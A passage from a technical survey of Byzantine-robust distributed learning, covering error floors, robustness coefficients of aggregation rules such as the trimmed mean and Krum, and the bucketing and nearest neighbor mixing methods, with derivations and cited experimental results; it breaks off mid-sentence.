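The difference between false messages and false data matters more for other questions, such as stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example changes. Stability affects how well the model does on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that Byzantine workers can make robust training less stable than poisoned data can. This problem is separate from the error floor, which would remain even if every honest worker had unlimited data.

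### Worst-case honest losses

The third premise is the most open to objection. The theorems prove only that some honest losses cause an unavoidable error. The proof uses quadratic losses chosen to make the two explanations equally plausible while placing their minima as far apart as possible. Real data may cause less error, so a measured value of G does not mean that training on those data must end with the error in the formula.

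Anyone who rejects the premise has to replace it with a specific assumption. Both explanations in the ten-worker example satisfy G-dissimilarity, so the server needs a further assumption to rule one out. Karimireddy and colleagues point to overparameterized models, where a single set of parameters can minimize every honest worker's loss. If the server may assume this, workers 1 and 2 can't both be honest, because no set of parameters minimizes both their loss and that of the six other honest workers. The exact requirement for deterministic algorithms, given by Liu and colleagues, is that any n − 2f or more workers in a group of n − f must have the same minimum as the whole group.

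Such an assumption is plausible for a large network trained to recognize digits, since an image of a digit has the same correct label whichever worker holds it, but less plausible for a model trained across hospitals whose patients respond differently to the same dose.

### The honest average as the target

The fourth premise is a choice of training goal. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya proposed in 2016, in which the server succeeds if its model minimizes some weighted average of the honest workers' losses, where the weights may be unequal. The quality of the result depends on how many honest workers have a positive weight and how small the smallest positive weight is.

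With this target, 0 is a correct answer in both versions of the ten-worker example. If workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine, 0 minimizes the average of all eight honest losses. If they are honest, 0 minimizes the average of the other six honest losses, which gives workers 1 and 2 zero weight. The impossibility disappears because the server may now ignore up to two honest workers.

The harm falls on workers whose data are unusual. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like others that filter outliers, may discard minorities with very different views. If the target must give every honest worker a positive weight, exact success is again impossible because, with z above 0, the answer must be greater than 0 if workers 1 and 2 are honest and exactly 0 if they are not.

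## How large the remaining error is

No algorithm can guarantee exact convergence, but the size of the remaining error depends on the algorithm. The most common algorithm is gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues proved an upper bound on its error that holds for every rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ, whatever the Byzantine workers send.

### Deriving the floor

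Suppose the honest loss is M-smooth, the honest workers satisfy (G,B)-dissimilarity and use all their data in every round, and the learning rate is 1/M. Let $g_t = \nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})$ be the honest gradient at the start of round t, and let $R_t$ be the vector the aggregation rule returns.

1. A smooth loss stays below a parabola that touches it at the current model. For the step $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - R_t/M$, this means
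$$L_H(\theta_t) \le L_H(\theta_{t-1}) - \frac{1}{M}\langle g_t, R_t \rangle + \frac{1}{2M}\|R_t\|^2,$$
where $\langle g_t, R_t \rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates.
2. Since $\|R_t - g_t\|^2 = \|R_t\|^2 - 2\langle g_t, R_t \rangle + \|g_t\|^2$, the inequality becomes
$$L_H(\theta_t) \le L_H(\theta_{t-1}) - \frac{1}{2M}\|g_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{2M}\|R_t - g_t\|^2.$$
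3. The rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and (G,B)-dissimilarity limits that variance. Therefore
$$\|R_t - g_t\|^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$
4. Substituting this into step 2, multiplying by 2M and rearranging gives
$$(1 - \kappa B^2)\|g_t\|^2 \le \kappa G^2 + 2M\left(L_H(\theta_{t-1}) - L_H(\theta_t)\right).$$
5. Now average over T rounds. In the sum of the loss differences, every loss except the first and the last cancels, so the sum is at most $\Delta_0 = L_H(\theta_0) - \min L_H$, the loss gap at the start.

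If κB² is below 1, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|g_t\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2} + \frac{2M\Delta_0}{(1 - \kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The term with Δ₀ falls as 1/T, and the term with G² is the error floor. The floor follows from Step 2, where the loss is sure to fall as long as the rule's error is shorter than the honest gradient. Near a stationary point, the honest gradient becomes short but the rule's error may not, in which case the attackers can cancel all progress.

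The bound applies to the average over all rounds, so the final model may be worse than the bound. The server doesn't know the honest gradient, so it can't use it to pick the best round, but it does know $R_t$. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, analyzes a version in which the server keeps the model for which $R_t$ was shortest. For B = 0, the squared honest gradient at that model is at most 4κG² plus a term that falls as 1/T.

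If the honest loss also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, a similar derivation limits the loss gap at the last model:

$$L_H(\theta_T) - \min L_H \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1 - \kappa B^2)} + e^{-\frac{\mu}{M}(1 - \kappa B^2)T}\,\Delta_0.$$

The factor 1 − κB² appears twice in the bound, so a larger B raises the error floor and slows training. With κB² = 2/3, the bound gives three times as many rounds to shrink the initial gap by the same factor as with B = 0. Allouah and colleagues saw this kind of slowdown in their regression experiments but left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

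### The smallest possible robustness coefficient

The floor grows with κ, so the best rule is the one with the smallest κ. The earlier example with five workers, which limits how small κ can be, extends to any n and f. Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. A rule with a finite κ must return exactly 0, because the zeros may all be honest. If f of the zeros come from Byzantine workers instead, the honest vectors are f ones and n − 2f zeros, with

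$$\text{mean} = \frac{f}{n-f}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}.$$

The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing this by the variance gives

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reached this minimum, but the trimmed mean does. If k Byzantine values survive the trimming in one coordinate, then at most f − k of the f values dropped at the top are Byzantine. At least k of the dropped values are therefore honest, and these are at least as large as every surviving value. Replacing the k surviving Byzantine values with k of these honest ones can't lower the average, so the trimmed mean is at most the mean of some n − 2f honest values. By the same argument for the values dropped at the bottom, it is at least the mean of some n − 2f honest values.

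In each coordinate, the squared distance between the mean of all n − f honest values and the mean of any n − 2f of them is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest values. The trimmed mean lies between two such subset means, so its squared error has the same bound. Summing the bounds over all coordinates gives κ = f/(n − 2f).

### Coefficients of the standard rules

Allouah and colleagues proved upper limits on κ for four standard rules. With r = f/(n − 2f), they are:

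| Rule | Upper limit on κ | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Smallest possible κ | r | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The limit for the trimmed mean is more than six times its true coefficient, r. The other limits may also be too high, but the true coefficients of Krum and the two medians can't be small. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, and the Byzantine workers all send +1, as in the mimic attack. All three rules return 1, although the honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so κ is at least 1. If the number of honest workers is odd, the same example gives a slightly lower bound on κ, never below 1/3.

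This example needs only one Byzantine worker among a thousand, so adding honest workers does not lower the guaranteed error floor of Krum or the medians toward zero unless the server mixes the vectors before aggregating them. Adding honest workers does lower the trimmed mean's guaranteed floor toward zero.

### Ten workers, two of them Byzantine

For n = 10, f = 2 and B = 0, the smallest possible κ is 1/3, so the upper bound on the remaining error is G²/3. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below G²/12, a quarter of that bound.

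The ten-worker example, in which two workers report a loss lowest at z and eight report one lowest at 0, shows that the upper bound is exact for this kind of algorithm. Any rule with a finite κ leads to 0. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, the honest gradient at 0 is −z/4. The error is the square of this gradient, z²/16. Since G² is 3z²/16, the error is exactly G²/3.

The lower bound of G²/12 comes from the original attack, which lets the server choose the midpoint between the possible minima. Under the stronger attack, the possible minima include z/4 and −z/4, and every algorithm can be left with a squared gradient of z²/16, or G²/3. The upper and lower bounds therefore match when B = 0. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below fG²/(n − 2f), and gradient descent with the trimmed mean guarantees that value.

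In this example, the floor guaranteed for the trimmed mean rises with B, to G²/2 at B² = 1, G² at B² = 2 and 10G² at B² = 2.9. The guarantee ends at B² = 3, as it must, because the breakdown point is then two Byzantine workers out of ten. For Krum and the medians, κ is at least 1, so this guarantee ends at B² = 1 or earlier.

### A comparison with actual training

Bounds like these can be far above the error that occurs in practice. Allouah and colleagues tested a bound that limits the eventual loss gap to 3κ/μ times the variance of the honest gradients at the minimum. They trained a least-squares regression model with 20 honest workers, each holding one data point, and 1 to 19 Byzantine workers. They used nearest neighbor mixing with the trimmed mean, ran 40,000 rounds and tried four attacks, including mimic.

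The bound predicted the final error well when few workers were Byzantine. When more than a quarter of them were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training, so the bound was too loose to be useful. The predicted and measured errors still followed similar curves on a logarithmic scale. Allouah and colleagues attribute the excess to constant factors in the proof.

This test used an estimate of κ, the largest ratio of squared error to variance in its runs. A different attack could have produced a larger ratio, so the test supports the form of the bound but doesn't show that the calculated values hold for every attack.

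### Why momentum removes only the noise

The derivation assumed that workers use all their data in every round. With random batches, the honest vectors also differ because of the within-worker noise σ², and the rule's expected squared error can be as large as κ(G² + σ²) when B = 0.

In ordinary training, a smaller learning rate reduces the effect of noise because the errors of many small steps cancel. When some workers are Byzantine, these errors may not cancel, because the attackers can use each round's noise to push the aggregate in the same direction, and smaller steps don't change that direction.

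With momentum, workers send running averages of their gradients, so the server applies the rule to vectors with less noise. After many rounds with momentum parameter β, the noise variance of each worker's vector is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. The heterogeneity doesn't shrink in this way. If the model barely moves, worker i's running average approaches its own exact gradient, $\nabla L_i$, which differs from the honest average however many rounds it covers.

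Suppose κ = 1/3, G² = 1 and σ² = 19. The bound on the rule's squared error is then 6.7 without momentum, 0.67 with β = 0.9 and 0.37 with β = 0.99. As β approaches 1, the bound approaches 0.33, its value for workers without noise.

The drawback of a very long average is that it includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. The proofs therefore link β to the learning rate γ. Ruan and colleagues set β = 1 − 32γM, so that workers average over more rounds when a smaller γ makes the model change more slowly. For a run of T rounds, they choose γ in proportion to 1/√T, so the contribution of the noise also falls as 1/√T.

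Allouah and colleagues had proved such a result for B = 0, with a floor of 36κG². Ruan and colleagues extended it to (G,B)-dissimilarity. With momentum, the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\kappa G^2 + \frac{(1+\kappa)\sigma^2 + \Delta_0}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

Without momentum, the bound has a further permanent term of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). Momentum removes this term but doesn't improve the 1/√T rate. (One summary formula in the paper has G and B interchanged. The version here follows its theorem.)

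### Noise and heterogeneity in experiments

Ruan and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small network on MNIST with 17 workers. They used the trimmed mean, the two medians and a variant of Krum that averages several selected vectors. The benchmark was training with momentum and the plain mean of the honest workers' vectors, a mean that a real server couldn't compute.

The first experiments had no attackers. When the workers' data were very different (Dirichlet α = 0.1) but each batch had 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed clearly below the benchmark. When the data were similar (α = 10) but each batch had a single image, training did much worse than the benchmark without momentum and came close to it with momentum.

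Further experiments combined very different data with single-image batches, first without attackers and then with four Byzantine workers, which flipped labels, reversed the signs of their gradients or used the "a little is enough" attack. Momentum helped in every case but never closed the gap to the benchmark. The results were the same for a larger network on CIFAR-10, again with 17 workers, with α = 0.5 and four images per batch.

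These experiments separate the two causes well because each of the first two settings makes one cause large and the other small. They are weaker evidence that the remaining gap is permanent. Heterogeneity may also slow training, as the factor 1 − κB² suggests, and a slowed run of limited length can end below the benchmark.

### A rule that errs as much as κ allows

Ruan and colleagues also proved that their floor is the best possible in one sense. For any G, B and κ with κB² < 1, they constructed losses and an aggregation rule for which the final squared gradient is at least of order κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. In every round, the rule makes an error within the limit set by κ, and these errors add up to a steady drift toward the wrong model. A similar construction with G = 0 gives a floor of order κσ²/(1 − κB²) for training without momentum.

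The theorem shows that no better guarantee is possible if all one knows about a rule is its κ. It doesn't show that a particular rule, such as the geometric median, makes such errors in every round, and a proof that used more of that rule's properties might give a lower error floor. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that work without a rule of this kind. The bound for all algorithms does cover them, but it depends on f/(n − 2f) instead of κ, so it is much lower when the rule is poor.

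The researchers also ran such a rule on a problem with one parameter, in which every worker was honest and the rule's squared error was always exactly κ times the variance. The final error grew with B². Raising κ from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2 increased the final error and narrowed the range of B² for which training worked. In theory, the upper limits of that range for these three values of κ are B² = 20, 10 and 5.

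### The fewest gradients needed to reach the floor

Shi and colleagues split the final error into a permanent part, which they call the Byzantine error, and an optimization error ε, which shrinks as the workers compute more gradients. They prove lower bounds on both for synchronous algorithms that use only gradients. They assume G-dissimilarity and measure error by the length of the honest gradient instead of its squared length.

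The permanent part is at least of order √κ·G, which agrees with the floor of κG² for the squared gradient. (They write κ as a product of the Byzantine fraction and another constant.) For nonconvex losses, the number of gradient computations needed to bring the other part down to ε is at least of order

$$\frac{M\Delta_0\,\kappa\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{M\Delta_0\,\sigma^2}{(n-f)\,\epsilon^4} + \frac{M\Delta_0}{\epsilon^2}.$$

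Without batch noise, only the last term remains, and halving ε takes four times as many gradients. With noise, it eventually takes sixteen times as many.

The term with n − f is the usual contribution of noise, which shrinks as the number of honest workers grows. The term with κ does not shrink in this way. Ignoring constant factors, it is κ(n − f) times as large as the term with n − f. With the smallest possible κ, that is 6.7 times for 5 Byzantine workers among 25, and 67 times for 50 among 250. Enlarging the system at the same Byzantine fraction therefore reduces only the smaller term.

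Shi and colleagues also designed algorithms to match these bounds, using acceleration and variance reduction, two standard ways to speed up training. For nonconvex losses, their algorithm matches both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, its guaranteed floor is √(M/μ) times the lower bound. None of these algorithms removes the floor, so further computation barely helps once ε is well below √κ·G.

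### The floor in newer optimizers

Newer optimizers change how the server turns the aggregate into a step, but the aggregate itself still contains the rule's error. In normalized momentum, the server divides the aggregated momentum by its length, so the learning rate alone sets the length of every step. This prevents overly long steps when the curvature of the loss grows with its gradient. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, prove that the shortest expected gradient over T rounds is at most

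$$4\kappa_1 G + \text{terms that fall as } T^{-1/4} \text{ or faster}.$$

Here κ₁ is the rule's largest error divided by the honest vectors' average distance from their mean. Batch noise appears only in the terms that shrink, so heterogeneity alone causes the remaining error.

Some error is unavoidable, but the floor of 4κ₁G that Bolatov and colleagues call irreducible is probably far too high. In the example with zeros and ones, κ₁ is at least (n − f)/(2(n − 2f)), so it never falls below 1/2, however few workers are Byzantine. With two Byzantine workers among ten, κ₁ is at least 2/3 and the floor is at least 2.7G. Squared, that is 7.1G², compared with G²/3 for ordinary gradient descent with the trimmed mean. The difference comes from measuring by plain distances, so it isn't evidence that normalized steps do worse.

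For Muon, which orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, Malinovsky and colleagues prove a bound with a permanent part of 4aG/(1 − 4aB), where a is the rule's largest error divided by the average distance between honest vectors. This part is zero if G is zero, but otherwise no choice of learning rate or momentum removes it. They note that the known impossibility results don't show that this constant is the best possible.

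Muon did much better than other optimizers in experiments that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. The 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, had very different data (α = 0.1). All optimizers used momentum and the geometric median with bucketing. Under the mimic attack, Muon reached 84.3% accuracy, averaged over the ten classes, and normalized gradient descent reached 44.3%. Normalized gradient descent reached only 49.0% even without an attack, so most of the difference probably comes from how fast each optimizer learns in 500 rounds.

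Comparing Muon's accuracy across values of α gives more information about the floor. With eight Byzantine workers sending a negative multiple of the honest mean, its accuracy was 90.1% for α = 10, 86.9% for α = 1 and 69.1% for α = 0.1. Malinovsky and colleagues describe these results as consistent with a floor caused by heterogeneity, but not as a measurement of that floor. Average accuracy can also hide larger losses in individual classes. In a separate test with five Byzantine workers and an attack that adapts to training, Muon's average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, while its accuracy on the worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

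### Misjudging the number of Byzantine workers

All these lower bounds assume that f is known. In practice, the server uses a guess, $\hat f$, for the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate, and the example with zeros and ones shows the harm a wrong guess does.

Suppose again that $n - \hat f$ workers send 0 and $\hat f$ workers send 1, so that a rule tolerating $\hat f$ Byzantine workers must return 0. If only f workers are Byzantine and all of them sent zeros, then $\hat f$ of the n − f honest vectors are ones. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives a coefficient of at least

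$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

The trimmed mean reaches this value as long as $\hat f$ is at least f, by an extension of the argument above. For $\hat f = f$ the formula gives the smallest possible κ, and for f = 0 it gives the cost of tolerating attackers who are absent. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean has these guarantees:

| Tolerated number $\hat f$ | Coefficient | Floor for B = 0 | Guarantee ends at B² = |
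|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | none | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33G² | 3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60G² | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00G² | 1 |

If the server tolerates too few Byzantine workers, the error can grow without limit. Suppose it tolerates one, but two send 1,000. The trimmed mean drops one of these values and keeps the other, which contributes 125 to the average of the eight values that remain. A larger false value would contribute proportionally more. Tolerating too many Byzantine workers adds a limited error when B is small, but can remove the guarantee altogether when B is large.

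In a large system with few attackers, a generous margin raises the coefficient less in absolute terms. With 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, tolerating ten attackers instead of two raises the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.11, still far below the coefficient of at least 1 for Krum and the medians.

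## Bucketing and resampling

Krum and the medians go wrong on heterogeneous data because they return what a majority sent, or what a single worker sent, and ignore everyone else. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed mixing the workers' vectors before aggregating them, so that no honest worker's data can be ignored round after round. Their method, bucketing, has three steps:

1. The server puts the n received vectors in random order.
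2. It cuts the list into groups of s vectors and averages each group. The last group may be smaller.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the geometric median, to the group averages.

The server draws a new order in every round. With s = 1 it only shuffles the vectors, which does not affect the result, and with s = n it computes the plain mean.

In the earlier example of the mimic attack, four honest workers send +1, four send −1, and two Byzantine workers copy a +1. The median of the ten values is +1, although the honest mean is 0. With s = 2, there are 945 ways to divide the ten values into pairs. In 900 of them, at least two pairs combine a +1 with a −1, and the median of the five averages is 0, equal to the honest mean. In the other 45, each pair contains two equal values, so the averages are three +1s and two −1s, and the median is again +1.

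Bucketing helps less if the two Byzantine workers send 1,000 instead. They usually land in different pairs and spoil two of the five averages, and the median is then the largest of the three honest averages. Across all shuffles, the median is still +1 in 54% of cases and 0 in the rest, whereas without bucketing it would always be +1.

### Resampling and the median of means

Resampling, an earlier version of bucketing, makes s copies of every vector, shuffles the sn copies and divides them into n groups of s. The robust rule then receives n averages instead of n/s, and each worker contributes to up to s of them. A Byzantine worker can therefore corrupt up to s of the n averages, about the same share as one of the n/s averages in bucketing.

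Karimireddy and colleagues compared resampling and bucketing on MNIST with 24 workers, three of them Byzantine, using the geometric median. Training converged at almost the same speed with both. They switched to bucketing because it gives the aggregation rule fewer vectors to process. Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of vectors, so buckets of two cut it to about a quarter.

Bucketing followed by a median resembles an older statistical method, the median of means, as Allouah and colleagues point out. To estimate a mean from data with occasional extreme values, a statistician can divide the sample into groups, average each group and take the median of the averages, so that a few extreme values spoil only a few groups. Any division into groups works if all the data come from one distribution. When workers have different data, bucketing needs its random shuffle, because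 a fixed division could put all the children's hospitals in one group, and the median could then leave out that group's average in every round.

Yi-Rui Yang and Wu-Jun Li independently used a similar technique for asynchronous training. Their server collects updates in buffers as they arrive and reassigns workers to buffers only when a timer runs out, so the buffer averages may not all have the same distribution.

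### Less variance, more contamination

Averaging makes the honest groups more alike. Compare two groups that contain only honest vectors, $a_1, \dots, a_s$ and $b_1, \dots, b_s$. The difference between their averages is

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}(a_k - b_k).$$

Let D be the expected squared distance between two randomly chosen honest vectors. If two groups contain the honest vectors $a_1, \dots, a_s$ and $b_1, \dots, b_s$, their averages differ by $\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}(a_i - b_i)$. Each difference $a_i - b_i$ has an expected squared length of D. Swapping $a_1$ and $b_1$ gives an equally likely shuffle and reverses the sign of $a_1 - b_1$, so the inner product of any two of the differences is zero on average. The expected squared distance between the group averages is therefore sD/s² = D/s, which is half of D for groups of two and a third of D for groups of three.

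Bucketing can also increase theství share of contaminated inputs. A single Byzantine vector can control the average of its group, because the attacker can make it as large as necessary. Each Byzantine vector belongs to one group, so at most f groups are contaminated, but the aggregator now receives about n/s group averages instead of n vectors. The contaminated share can therefore be s times the original Byzantine fraction.

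Splitting 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, into groups of two gives 13 groups, at most five of which are contaminated. The Byzantine share rises from 20% of workers to at most 38% of groups, which a median can still tolerate. Groups of three give nine groups, and in 36% of shuffles the five Byzantine workers all land in different ones. They then control a majority of the groups and can move the median as far as they like.

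### Choosing the group size

Karimireddy and colleagues make the groups as large as the aggregation rule allows. If p is the largest contaminated share that the rule can handle, they set

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{p\,n}{f} \right\rfloor.$$

Here p must be below 1/2 for the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, and below 1/4 for Krum. With this choice, they prove that the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is at most of order (f/n)D, whereas previous analyses gave an error of order D however few workers were Byzantine. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound has an extra factor equal to the number of model parameters, which would make the bound useless for a neural network. They suspected that this factor came from how they measured noise, and the later bound on κ by Allouah and colleagues doesn't contain it.

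Krum's lower tolerance comes from a difficulty in its proof. The variance limits how far a fixed honest vector is likely to be from the mean, but Krum chooses its vector after seeing all of them, and the chosen one could be unusually far away. The original analysis of Krum overlooked this. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the problem with an argument that works only if less than a quarter of the groups are contaminated. The constant in their bound is also large, at least 85, so for Krum the bound falls below D itself only if about 1% of workers or fewer are Byzantine. (The later limit on κ covers Krum with any Byzantine minority.)

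The largest permitted s is not necessarily the best one. For either median, one can apply the limit κ ≤ 4(1 + r)² to the group averages, with r = f/(m − 2f) for m groups. The honest groups' variance is about 1/s of the honest workers' variance, so dividing the limit by s gives a rough limit on the expected squared error, as a multiple of the honest workers' variance. For 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, the results are:

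| Group size s | Groups | Largest contaminated share | Limit on κ | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 10% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 40% | 36 | 1.8 |

Groups of 10 cut the limit to a sixth. Groups of 20 are still permitted but are worse, because the median has little protection when two of the five groups are contaminated.

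Bucketing may not help when many workers are Byzantine. With five Byzantine workers among 25, for example, groups of two raise the limit on the medians' error from 7.1 to 14.2. The true errors may be well below these limits, so bucketing could still help in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

In theory, bucketing has no guaranteed benefit for the trimmed mean at any group size. Allouah and colleagues proved that its κ is at most 6r(1 + r), and the same calculation then gives a limit on the error that rises with s. For 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.13 without bucketing, 0.17 with groups of five and 0.27 with groups of ten. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, groups of two give nine averages, and the trimmed mean keeps only the middle one in each coordinate, so it becomes the coordinate-wise median. Allouah and colleagues note this equivalence in their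 experiments, where the two rules have identical results.

### Results with groups of two

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two MNIST tests with s = 2. In one, nobody attacked but some digits were rare. In the other, five of 25 workers carried out the mimic attack. The table gives the test accuracies when workers held different data, in percent, and the change from the same test without bucketing, in percentage points:

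| Rule | No attackers | Change | Mimic attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.74 | −0.01 | 92.67 | −0.06 |
| Krum | 93.27 | +3.37 | 53.15 | +15.82 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.59 | +15.23 | 78.60 | +14.33 |
| Geometric median | 97.34 | +14.74 | 91.17 | +12.24 |
| Centered clipping | 98.75 | −0.03 | 92.56 | +1.03 |

Without attackers, accuracy rose from 80.36 to 95.59% with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.60 to 97.34% with the geometric median. These large gains don't show that the models learned the rarest digits. In both the training and test sets, the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest, and each digit was about half as common as the next more common one. A model that recognized only the six most common digits could therefore score 98.5%.

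Under the mimic attack, accuracy with the geometric median rose from 78.93 to 91.17%, close to that with the mean. Accuracy with Krum rose only from 37.33 to 53.15%. Krum still returns the average of a single group, so each step uses data from at most two workers, and in this test most workers held only one or two digits. The theory does not support groups of two for Krum here, because with a fifth of the workers Byzantine and p below 1/4, the formula gives s = 1.

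Karimireddy and colleagues also counted how often Krum selected each of 20 workers while the Byzantine ones flipped labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected Byzantine workers almost every time. With buckets of two or three, it spread its selections more evenly across the workers.

They also tested four other attacks with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and report that bucketing improved almost every rule under all of them. One of these attacks was weak because the Byzantine workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1, which shortens the plain mean by 22% but leaves its direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary averaging can handle this attack. A test of group size used the same attack, with 53 workers and centered clipping. Training converged faster with larger groups, but groups of two were good enough and still worked when almost a quarter of the workers were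 Byzantine.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping for practical use, or the geometric median with bucketing and momentum if a good clipping radius is hard to find.

### Unlucky shuffles

Allouah and colleagues objected in 2023 that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over shuffles, and in some rounds may not reduce it at all. For any shuffle and group size, there are honest vectors whose variance bucketing doesn't reduce. If all the vectors within each group are equal, each group average equals its members, and the averages differ as much as the original vectors did. The 45 bad pairings in the ten-worker example are of this kind. Attackers can do the most damage in such rounds, they argue.

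The shuffle doesn't depend on the vectors, so a completely useless one becomes rare as the number of workers grows. If ten honest workers send +1 and ten send −1, a random division into pairs matches every worker with one that sent the same value only once in 733 rounds on average. Partly useless shuffles are more common, but even in a bad round the error stays finite as long as the contaminated groups are a minority, because the rule still has a finite κ for the group averages. The error becomes unlimited only if the groups are so large that the attackers can control half of them or more.

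Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with bucketing reduces the expected squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, to order (f/n)G². They also proved a lower bound of the same order for all algorithms, so no other method can improve on bucketing by more than a constant factor. The bucketing guarantee allows for an occasional bad round, because its proof requires only that the average error be small.

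Bucketing doesn't guarantee an error limit for each individual run, because the result depends on a random shuffle. If workers use all their data in every round, a rule without random steps has an error limit that holds every time. With random batches, both guarantees hold only on average, but Allouah and colleagues consider the one without shuffling stronger, since batches are a normal part of training and the shuffle adds another source of uncertainty.

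They also found signs of the problem in practice. On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17, the rule's error in each round, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, was larger and less stable with bucketing than with their own method, nearest neighbor mixing. In one of their MNIST tests, under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy with no mixing and 40% with bucketing.

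### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Erbani and colleagues tested bucketing with 17 workers and averaged the accuracy over four aggregation rules, five attacks and the whole of training. Their tests included very different data (α = 0.3) and Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Byzantine workers | MNIST, without | MNIST, with | Purchase100, without | Purchase100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
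| 2 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 84.6 | 89.6 | 44.4 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Bucketing added about five points with four Byzantine workers and nothing with six or eight, probably because the group size is limited. With six Byzantine workers among 17, groups of two would give nine groups, six of which could be contaminated. The largest safe group size is therefore 1, at which bucketing has no effect. When the workers' data were more similar (α = 3), bucketing changed these averages by less than a point even with two or four Byzantine workers, usually for the worse.

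Wang and colleagues tested bucketing beyond the limit on MNIST, with 20 workers and half of the data sorted by digit. The Byzantine workers sent a large negative multiple of the honest mean. Rules with bucketing failed when more than four workers were Byzantine, while the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least six.

This threshold is expected with groups of two, because five Byzantine workers can contaminate half of the ten groups, and they do so in 52% of shuffles. The server could have switched to s = 1 at that point and kept the original rule's tolerance if f were known. When f has to be guessed, bucketing has the same problem as the trimmed mean, because a group size suited to four attackers gives no protection against five.

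## Nearest neighbor mixing

Bucketing depends on a random shuffle, and it can raise the share of contaminated inputs. Nearest neighbor mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both problems. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, itself included:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j,$$

where $N_i$ contains worker i and the n − f − 1 workers whose vectors are closest to $x_i$. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the n averages.

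The groups have n − f members because there are n − f honest workers. If an honest worker's nearest neighbors are the other honest workers, its group's average is the honest mean.

### Two examples by hand

In the earlier example with five workers, the honest ones send 0, 1, 2 and 9, whose mean is 3, and the Byzantine one sends −10. The server averages each value with its three nearest neighbors. The table also gives the averages for a false value of −6:

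| Value sent | Average if the false value is −10 | Average if the false value is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| False value | −1.75 | −0.75 |

With −10, the median of the averages is 3, exactly the honest mean, whereas the median without mixing is 1. The false value is too far away to be among any honest worker's nearest neighbors. With −6, the workers that sent 0 and 1 are closer to the false value than to 9, so their averages include −6 and leave out 9. The median of the averages is then −0.75, so the less extreme false value does more damage, and the result is worse than the 1 obtained without mixing.

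In the ten-worker example, four honest workers send +1, four send −1, and two Byzantine workers send 1,000. With mixing, every honest worker's average is 0, so the median is also 0, the true average of the honest workers' values. With buckets of two, the median was +1 in 54% of shuffles. Mixing does less well if the two Byzantine workers copy an honest worker's +1, as in the mimic attack. The six workers that sent +1 then have an average of 0.5 and the other four have 0, so the median is 0.5. This is half the error of the median without mixing, but buckets of two give exactly 0 in 95% of shuffles.

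### Why mixing reduces the error

The main lemma of Allouah and colleagues covers all such cases. If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

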